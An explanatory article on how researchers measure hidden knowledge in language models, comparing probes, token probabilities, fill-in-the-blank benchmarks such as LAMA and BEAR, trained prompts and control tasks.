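# How researchers define and measure hidden knowledge in language models

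## Facts, answers and scores: what has to be measured

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In the process it learns many facts, which people now routinely ask it for. Sometimes the model gives a wrong answer even though another measurement, usually one taken inside the network, points to the right one. Researchers use the term hidden knowledge for the amount by which a model's internal knowledge exceeds the knowledge its outputs express. If such knowledge exists, developers might be able to bring it out and make models more accurate. It might also surface when nobody has asked for it and reveal something sensitive. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) mentions this concern and formally defines hidden knowledge.

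How big the difference is, or whether there is one at all, depends heavily on how one measures each side.

### A fact, a question and an answer

In most of the experiments, a fact is represented as a triple of subject, relation and object. The standard example, (Dante, born-in, Florence), comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to query a language model as if it were a database. Triples are convenient for testing because a template can turn the subject and relation into a question ("Where was Dante born?"), and the object serves as the answer key. The object's type also shows which wrong answers are plausible. Florence is a city, so Ravenna, the city where Dante died, makes a good distractor.

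A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its parameters alone, without documents or search. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, gave the task this name by analogy with a student who has to memorise the material before an exam. They also faced a problem that affects every later study, which is how to decide whether an answer is right. Their automatic grader accepted only exact matches with the key. They checked by hand 150 answers that it had marked wrong and found that 20 were correct but worded differently, 20 were correct but missing from the key, and 17 were responses to questions that could not be answered without further context. Correcting for these cases gave an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with about 35% for the best automatic scores on the same dataset. Strict grading can therefore underestimate how much a model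 knows.

### From token probabilities to a written answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Suppose "Florence" is a single token with probability 0.4. "The city of Florence" might need four tokens, with probabilities 0.05, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.04. Both answers are correct and state the same fact about Dante, but the first is about ten times as probable because of how it is phrased.

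To produce text, a program must choose tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer, though not always the most probable one. Suppose the question asks for an author, and the first token is "John" with probability 0.5 or "Mary" with probability 0.35. Greedy decoding chooses "John". If no surname after "John" has a probability above 0.4, the full name it writes has a probability of at most 0.2. If one surname after "Mary" has a probability of 0.95, that full name would have been more probable, at about 0.33.

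Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, *T*, first sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. Three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lowering the temperature towards zero gives greedy decoding, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal (*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, 2024). At any positive temperature, even the least probable token keeps a probability above zero (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Almost any answer can therefore turn up with enough draws, which matters for definitions that count a fact as known if one of *k* samples contains it (pass@k).

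A single written answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows. A wrong greedy answer shows little more than that a wrong token had the highest probability at some step. Gekhman and colleagues add that the output can change with the phrasing of the question, and that one right answer is not enough to show that the model knows the fact, since a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

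### Hidden states and probes

A language model does a long computation between reading a question and producing the first token of its answer. The models in these studies consist mostly of a stack of layers, and at each token position they carry a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, up through the stack. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that only the final layer's state feeds the output directly: a matrix converts it into one raw score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. An earlier state may carry information that never reaches the output.

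A probe is the usual tool for finding it. The researcher collects questions with candidate answers, labels each answer correct or wrong, runs the model over every pair and records a hidden state *h*, often the one at the last token. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from *h*. In a linear probe the classifier is only a weighted sum pushed through a curve that runs from 0 to 1:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

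Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and the test uses pairs that the probe has not seen.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low because probes extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its training labels, so its score may reflect the probe more than the model. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on scrambled labels and seeing how well it still does. A high score shows only that a classifier can find the information in the model. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes an answer.

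### Scoring by rank: AUC

Probes and token probabilities both give each candidate answer a score, so researchers can measure how well either one separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four correct-wrong pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, where chance would give 0.5. Accuracy also requires a cut-off above which an answer counts as "correct". A cut-off of 0.3 classifies three of the four answers properly, and a cut-off of 0.5 only two. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it can be high even when a model's yes-or-no verdicts are useless.

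Pooling answers to different questions can distort the result. Suppose the answers scored 0.9 and 0.6 belong to one question and those scored 0.4 and 0.2 belong to another. The correct answer then scores higher within each question, and the single mistake comes from comparing the wrong answer to the first question (0.6) with the correct answer to the second (0.4). Pooling can also make a scoring method look better than it is. A score that reflects only how familiar a question is will do well on a pooled test if most of the correct answers come from familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore count pairs separately for each question, in a measure they call K.

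### Two accuracies that do not subtract

The obvious experiment with these tools is to train a probe and subtract the share of questions the model answers correctly from the probe's accuracy. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They reported a "full 40% difference" between probe accuracy and generation accuracy, which they interpreted as a major gap between the information inside the model and in its output.

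The two accuracies come from different tasks. Each probe had to classify the answer in a question-answer pair as true or false, using a dataset of 5,918 pairs. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%, and calling every answer false would give about 56%, based on the dataset's average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. The model had to write an answer, and a grader judged 31.6% of its answers true. In a multiple-choice version, where the model was correct if it gave the truthful answer the highest probability, it scored 25.7%. Guessing would score 20% with one truthful answer and four false ones. Written answers have no natural chance level because, as Li and colleagues note, a model that always replies "no comment" gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The best probe's accuracy is 52 points above the written score and 58 above the multiple-choice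 score, but the reported difference is 40.

A large gap between "internal" and "expressed" knowledge can appear even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a scoring rule places the right answer above any one wrong answer 83% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the same rule places the right answer above all four wrong answers 47% of the time (0.83 to the fourth power), and above all nine wrong answers 19% of the time. Reporting the 83% as "internal" and the 19% as "expressed" would give a 64-point gap, even though both figures come from the same rule.

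A meaningful comparison therefore changes one thing only, the scoring function:

$$\text{hidden knowledge} = M(S_{\text{internal}}, F, C) - M(S_{\text{external}}, F, C)$$

Here *M* is the metric, *F* the set of facts and *C* the set of candidate answers, and all three must be the same on both sides of the comparison. *Inside-Out* builds its definition on this requirement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) also compute one AUC for the probe and one for the output on identical trials in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They argue that open-ended generation cannot establish hidden knowledge.

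Testing probes and output probabilities on the same items often shrinks the gap between them a good deal. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on the same two-way choices from three datasets: yes-no search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false assertions (CREAK).

| Dataset | Model | Output accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
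|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 2.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |

On four of the six lines the difference is under 5 points. It is larger on CREAK, where the outputs score at about chance level, but this may reflect the single prompt template used more than the models. Liu and colleagues thought better prompts probably existed.

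### Three questions for every case

Subtracting one score from the other is valid when both use the same facts, candidate answers and metric. The meaning of the difference still depends on what counts as knowing a fact, how much access to the model each measurement has, and how much training the measuring instrument receives.

The field has no agreed definition of knowing. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) called the field's use of the word haphazard. They set out five definitions from philosophy and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each.

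| Definition | Someone knows *p* when | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | *p* is true and they believe it, consistently with their other beliefs | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | *p* is true, and they believe it with justification | 47% agree | 57% agree |
| Sui generis (Williamson) | they know it; knowledge is basic and has no simpler parts | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
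| Virtue (Zagzebski) | they reach *p* through an act of intellectual virtue, aiming at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive (Austin) | they believe *p*, and the belief helps them predict correctly | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition chosen. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The true-belief definition requires consistency, so under it the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the predictive definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time. The experiments on hidden knowledge mostly use a looser standard than either definition. They check whether the right answer ranks above other answers to the same question, without testing what follows from it.

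Researchers must decide which kinds of access to a model count as external. A chat user sees only text. A researcher may also see token probabilities and, if the weights can be downloaded, hidden states. *Inside-Out* counts token probabilities as external, which makes a gap between internal and external knowledge harder to find. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.35. A test that scores only the greedy output counts this as a failure, but a test that compares probabilities gives credit for every other wrong answer that is less likely than the correct one.

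Comparing a probe with the model's output favours the probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples and the model usually answers without any. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL, which means training the model further, on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7% on BoolQ. The imbalance persists in current work. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models register what kind of tool a request needs, compares probes fitted on 1,600 labelled requests with the same models prompted with four examples.

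Fine-tuning the output side doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because it changes the model's weights. A better score afterwards may come from facts the model learned during fine-tuning rather than facts it already knew. Training a probe raises the same concern on a smaller scale, so Gekhman and colleagues require that a probe not be trained on the fact it will test.

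## Fill-in-the-blank tests: a fact is known if its answer comes first

Under an early and influential definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence that states the fact. Petroni and colleagues adopted this definition in 2019 for a test they named LAMA (Language Model Analysis). The format suited BERT, the best model they tested, because BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. The models behind today's chatbots are causal, meaning they predict each token only from the ones before it.

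### How LAMA works

For most of the facts, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". A program inserts the subject, blanks out the object and records the probability the model gives each of about 21,000 tokens shared by all the tested models. The fact scores 1 if the token in the answer key has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The average over all facts is precision at 1, or P@1. When a question has several right answers, such as the neighbours of a country, the program removes the other known right answers before ranking.

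Every answer had to be a single token. Longer answers require extra choices, such as how to correct for length, and Petroni and colleagues thought these would obscure what they wanted to measure. The restriction excludes many facts, because models split words differently. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) calculated that a later model, RoBERTa-base, would lose an average of 63% of the facts per relation, including every fact about which instrument a musician plays.

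LAMA's largest part has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, an open database, covering 41 relations. BERT-large ranked the right token first for 32.3% of them. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capitals, but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several answers and an answer can fit several subjects. On a smaller set of facts about births and deaths, it scored 10.5%. The baseline for the Wikidata facts is high, since always giving a relation's most common answer scores 22.0%.

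### The same fact in other words

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that any single template gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. For example, a model might have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu" and still fail on "Barack Obama was born in ___". To raise the bound without changing BERT-base's weights, they collected new wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and object of a fact, and made others by translating templates into German and back.

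| Rule for BERT-base | Facts counted as known (%) |
|---|---|
| First with LAMA's own template | 31.1 |
| First with the best single wording per relation | 34.1 |
| First after a weighted combination of wordings | 39.6 |
| First with at least one wording | 52.6 |

Small changes in wording could affect scores a great deal. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about sporting positions added 23 points for that relation. Jiang and colleagues used a separate set of facts to choose and weight the wordings, which is a mild form of prompt training, so it is unclear how much the prompt itself contributes to the scores.

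Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested paraphrases more systematically. They assembled 328 hand-checked templates for 38 relations and limited the model's choices to possible objects of the relation. BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording. The share of facts it "knows" more than doubles if one correct wording is enough instead of all of them. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, the model correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar.

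Each extra paraphrase also gives the model another chance to hit the answer by luck, so the "at least one" figure can overstate what it knows. The "every wording" rule can understate it, because one awkward paraphrase is enough to fail a fact. Consistency by itself doesn't prove much either. A model that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent, and it is right 23.1% of the time.

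### Right answers that are guesses

The high score for common answers suggests that some of BERT's successes may be guesses. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this by building a second dataset with LAMA's 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set. Its answers hardly adapted, as its five most frequent predictions for each relation made up 52% of its responses, while the five most common correct answers covered under 8% of the new questions.

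Some of that fall may instead come from rare answers, which count for more in a balanced set. Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT does better on objects that its training text mentions often. Cao and colleagues tested the template's influence more directly by hiding the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the answers to these prompts correlated above 0.6 with the answers to the full ones, so the template alone had largely determined which answers the model favoured.

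Some of the gain from better wording may therefore come from matching the dataset's common answers. For the relation between people and where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template describes the wrong relation, but it scores higher because the places it makes likely happen to be common answers in the dataset. Jiang and colleagues had noticed part of the problem and also reported a stricter average that gives every distinct answer equal weight. Always giving the most common answer scores only 2.2% on that measure. Their best combination of wordings raised BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6% on it, less than half the gain on the ordinary average.

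A guess can also come from the subject's name. A model that has learned nothing about Astrid Lindgren may still complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) try to separate such cases from real recall. They label a completion as guesswork if it is the right type of answer but fails to reach the model's top three under at least five paraphrases. A stable answer counts as heuristic if a surface cue, such as the form of a name, can explain it. They collect clear examples by asking about invented people, since no model can have memorised facts about them. An answer counts as exact recall if it is stable and correct, no such cue explains it, and the subject's Wikipedia page gets enough visits that the model has probably memorised the fact.

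They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of these completions probably rest on surface cues and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Page views only approximate what was in the training text, so the counts are rough, but a correct first answer is clearly much weaker evidence of knowledge than the LAMA definition assumes.

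### A right answer in second place

The first-place rule can also err the other way. BERT put the correct token among its top ten for about 60% of LAMA's Wikidata facts, almost twice as often as it put it first. One of the examples that Jiang and colleagues give shows what a near miss looks like. DirectX is a Microsoft product, and BERT gave these probabilities (converted here from logarithms) to five companies:

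| Company | "DirectX is developed by ___" | "DirectX is created by ___" |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (correct) | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Intel | 0.346 | 0.100 |
| IBM | 0.063 | below 0.032 |
| Google | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Nokia | 0.028 | below 0.032 |

Under the first-place rule, the fact counts as unknown with the first wording and known with the second. The result changed because Intel's probability fell, while Microsoft's barely changed.

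Gekhman and colleagues' measure K is the share of wrong answers that score lower than the right one, so it changes less sharply when a prompt is reworded than a test of whether the right answer comes first. With "developed by", Microsoft scores higher than three of the four wrong answers, so K is 0.75, and with "created by" it scores higher than all four, so K is 1. K can be calculated from a probe's scores as well as from output probabilities.

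The pairwise score also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of rivals. Without Intel on the list, Microsoft would score 1 under both wordings. Adding twenty companies that ranked below Microsoft would raise the "developed by" score from 0.75 to 0.96 without any change in the model.

### Ranking whole statements from a closed list

LAMA marks some answers wrong for reasons that have little to do with facts. Given "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large gave "dogs" a probability of about 0.74 and "dog" about 0.09. The correct answer was listed as "dog", so the model's top answer counted as wrong. Restricting the candidates to a fixed list of plausible answers removes alternatives like "dogs".

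BEAR, the benchmark by Wiland and colleagues, does this and drops the blank altogether. For each fact it writes out one complete sentence per candidate, has the model score every sentence, and counts the fact as known if the true sentence scores highest. In their example, the candidates for Uganda's capital get these log-likelihoods (the logarithm of the sentence's probability, where closer to zero is more probable):

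| Statement | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

Answers can now be any length, and the test also works on causal models. For a causal model, the sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A masked model doesn't give this sum directly, so BEAR hides each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the log-probability of each token when it is hidden in its turn.

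The dataset has 7,731 facts across 60 relations. Wiland and colleagues balanced the answers within each relation, unlike in LAMA, where "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents. They also removed subjects that contain the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its maker. Random choice scores 4.7%, BERT-large 19.9%, GPT-2 XL 26.2% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. Balancing prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same popular answer, but string matching misses names that only hint at the answer, such as a Swedish-sounding one, so some correct answers are probably still educated guesses. Wording also still affects some models' scores. On capitals, BERT-base's accuracy dropped by about 80% when the template used the phrase "governmental seat", while the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

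### What else a likelihood measures

A sentence's likelihood depends on its wording as well as its truth. Longer answers, such as "The city of Florence", tend to score lower. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens corrects for length but can overcorrect. Suppose "gift" is one token with probability 0.10, while "souvenir" is three tokens with probabilities 0.03, 0.5 and 0.99, which multiply to only 0.015. The average log-probability per token is about −1.4 for "souvenir" and −2.3 for "gift", so averaging ranks the much less likely word higher. Wiland and colleagues, who give a version of this example without numbers, found that summing the token log-probabilities generally works better than averaging them on BEAR.

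Synonyms are harder to deal with. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that all the ways of writing an answer share a limited amount of probability. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the other option is written "U.S. of A.". The same problem occurs in LAMA. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of ___", BERT-large gave "cardinal" 0.091, "Pope" 0.082 and "pope" 0.074. The two spellings of "pope" total 0.156, well above "cardinal", but the answer key accepted only the lower-case one, which came third. Limiting the choices to "pope" and "cardinal" would still produce "cardinal".

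*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this cannot happen when the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. The papal example does not meet this condition, because the gap is under 0.02 and the probability of "Pope" alone is larger than the gap.

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing out how likely each answer is in general:

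$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

The score measures how much the question raises an answer's probability compared with a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:", that leaves the question out. A rare phrase like "U.S. of A." can therefore score well even if its probability remains low. Researchers compared this score with the plain probability and the per-token average, using the largest GPT-3 model and several multiple-choice tests.

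| Test | Plain probability (%) | Per-token average (%) | Divided by generic probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

None of the three scores is best in every case, and on OpenBookQA the choice of score can change the result by 25 points with the same model, questions and candidates. A gap of that size between a probe and one of these scores could therefore come from a poor choice of score.

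### What the tests are for now

Likelihood ranking is still routine. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) notes that lm-evaluation-harness, a common software package for testing models, uses it as a standard method across hundreds of benchmarks. Work on factual knowledge now mostly uses these tests to compare models or methods under fixed conditions, where some of the distortions affect both sides alike. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses LAMA to check that models trained on anonymised text have picked up few facts. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses BEAR to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and *Under the Influence* (2026) uses it to evaluate methods that trace a model's answers to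 particular training texts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compares hard and random sets of wrong answers to distinguish precise knowledge from shallow cues when facts carry over between languages.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) used BEAR in *From Data to Knowledge* to study how often a model must see a fact to learn it. They trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences in which each fact's subject and object appear together. Overall accuracy ranged from 28.0% to 34.4%, but on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences it was between 79% and 89%. They doubted that a model starts to know a fact at a clear moment, because it can get an answer right at one stage of training and wrong later, or infer it from related facts. They therefore modelled the chance of a correct answer as a curve that rises with the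 number of sentences.

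## Trained prompts and random networks: reading a fact or teaching it

Jiang and colleagues raised BERT's score by using a separate set of facts to choose among prompts written as ordinary sentences. Researchers soon let an algorithm write the whole prompt. These trained prompts score higher still, but it is harder to tell whether the model already held the extra right answers or the training examples put them into the prompt. Bringing out what a model already holds is usually called elicitation, and adding something new is called teaching. Anything that learns from correct answers, whether a prompt, a probe or a fine-tuned copy of the model, can do both at once.

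### A prompt made of numbers

An early method called AutoPrompt searched BERT's vocabulary for five tokens per relation that made the correct answers likely. The resulting prompts are close to gibberish. The prompt for positions that people have held, for example, was "[S] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___".

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens at all. A token enters the model as a vector, which in BERT-base has 768 numbers, and the model will accept vectors that match no word. Their method, OptiPrompt, places a few free vectors beside the subject and the blank, five in the basic version. It adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that lowers an error. For a relation *r*, the error is

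$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid s, v_1, \dots, v_5)$$

Here *D_r* is the set of training facts, each with a subject *s* and an object *o*, and the *v*'s are the trained vectors. If BERT gives "Florence" a probability of 0.5 when the subject is Dante, that fact adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. BERT's weights stay fixed during training. Each relation gets its own vectors, trained on 800 facts, with another 200 for checking progress. None of these facts appear in LAMA.

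The best version starts training from the word vectors of LAMA's own template. It scored 48.6% on LAMA with BERT-base, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt and 31.1% for the hand-written templates. On capitals, however, the hand-written templates scored 68.0% and the trained prompts 59.6%. Taken at face value, the overall result means that BERT-base stores over 50% more facts than Petroni and colleagues found with their templates.

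### What the training facts give away

A LAMA score is a lower bound on a model's knowledge only if the prompt itself supplies none of the answers. That seemed a safe assumption, because the fact that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues tested it by trying to answer LAMA's questions without a language model. Always giving the answer most common in the training facts was right 17.3% of the time. They then fitted a Naive Bayes classifier, which scores each possible answer by how common it is and how often it goes with each word *w* in the subject's name:

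$$\text{score}(o) = P(o \mid r) \prod_{i} P(o \mid w_i)$$

This simple counting method answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly. It named the right manufacturer 62.0% of the time, because product names like Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe include the maker's name. It also got 59.6% of the questions about which body an organisation belongs to right, apparently because an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

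To test whether a trained prompt can pick up such patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, so that the network had no training on text, and trained new prompts for it. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the facts right, compared with 50.8% on the normal BERT-base (this comparison used a slightly smaller test set). Random versions of three other models scored between 16.9% and 19.6%.

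Most of these right answers came from prompts that made the network repeat one word. On LAMA's continent questions, OptiPrompt scored 72.3%, the same as always answering "Antarctica". On the languages people speak, it scored 25.3%. The most common answer accounted for only 7.3 points of that, so the prompt was doing slightly more than making the network repeat one word, perhaps getting it to switch between English and French. On birthplaces, OptiPrompt scored 0.3%.

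Subtracting the random network's score from BERT's leaves 30.9%, almost the same as the 30.6% that the hand-written templates scored on these facts. This difference could understate BERT's knowledge, because BERT may also know some of the facts that the random network got right by repetition. The difference could also overstate that knowledge, because a prompt may exploit the training facts better on a trained model than on a random one. AutoPrompt shows that the control can miss this second effect. Its prompts scored zero on the random network, but on the normal BERT they produced the most common training answer over 95% of the time for six relations. The "explorers voting municipal" prompt makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

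Even ordinary-looking sentences can do this. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts differs from LAMA's by one word, "has the position of a ___" instead of "has the position of ___". The extra "a" raises the share of BERT's answers that are "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" is the correct answer in 27.3% of cases.

### Splitting the facts

Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA's facts into "easy" and "hard" ones. A fact is easy if the Naive Bayes classifier predicts it, or if BERT predicts it after starting with random weights or random token vectors and being fine-tuned on the training facts. All other facts are hard.

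| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts (%) | 23,493 hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best single wording (Jiang and colleagues) | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt beats them by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. Weighted by group size, roughly two-thirds of OptiPrompt's improvement comes from facts that could be predicted from the training examples alone.

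The pattern is clearest for facts about which instrument a person plays. OptiPrompt gets 88.1% of the easy ones right but only 1.4% of the hard ones, compared with 7.5% of the hard ones for the hand-written template. Training a prompt can therefore hide facts as well as reveal them. With both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, the model places Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, but with one of Jiang and colleagues' sentences, the same model answers "Europe".

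Still, the 8.7-point gain on hard facts is probably partly real elicitation. BERT's prediction for where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked is "London" with the hand-written template and "Oslo" with OptiPrompt. But Zhong and colleagues warn that some hard facts may be predictable in ways their three classifiers missed. The split also cannot show that BERT lacks the easy facts, since it predicts 41.5% of them correctly with no prompt training. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still called it unclear whether the gains from optimised prompts come from new knowledge leaking into the model.

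### Random labels for probes

Researchers who study grammar with probes had already run into this problem. A probe can learn to label nouns and verbs from hidden states, but with enough training examples it might learn the grammar itself and use the hidden state only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how easily a probe can learn a task this way.

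Their control task keeps the words and replaces the labels with random ones. Every distinct word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. If "run" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The highest score it can expect is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

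$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

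The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large network learns meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes words easier to tell apart.

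*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because its control task is unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a trained prompt scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same study contradicted that ranking. The paper's explanation is that the language model can help memorise random labels, so success on them need not be due to the probe alone.

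### When the label is "this answer is correct"

Random labels need adjustment before they can test a probe for correct answers. In part-of-speech probing, labels are assigned to words, and the same words appear in training and testing. If each question-answer pair received its own random label, a probe could not predict the labels of new pairs, and every probe would score about 50% on them. Selectivity would then be the probe's ordinary accuracy minus 50 percentage points, which adds no information beyond the accuracy itself.

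The random label must be assigned to something that recurs across questions, such as the answer. Suppose "Florence" is labelled correct in every question and "Ravenna" wrong. A probe that scores well on new questions must be getting the answer's identity from the hidden state and applying a memorised label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for probes that predict whether transferring a hidden state from a model's worked reasoning will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1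 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

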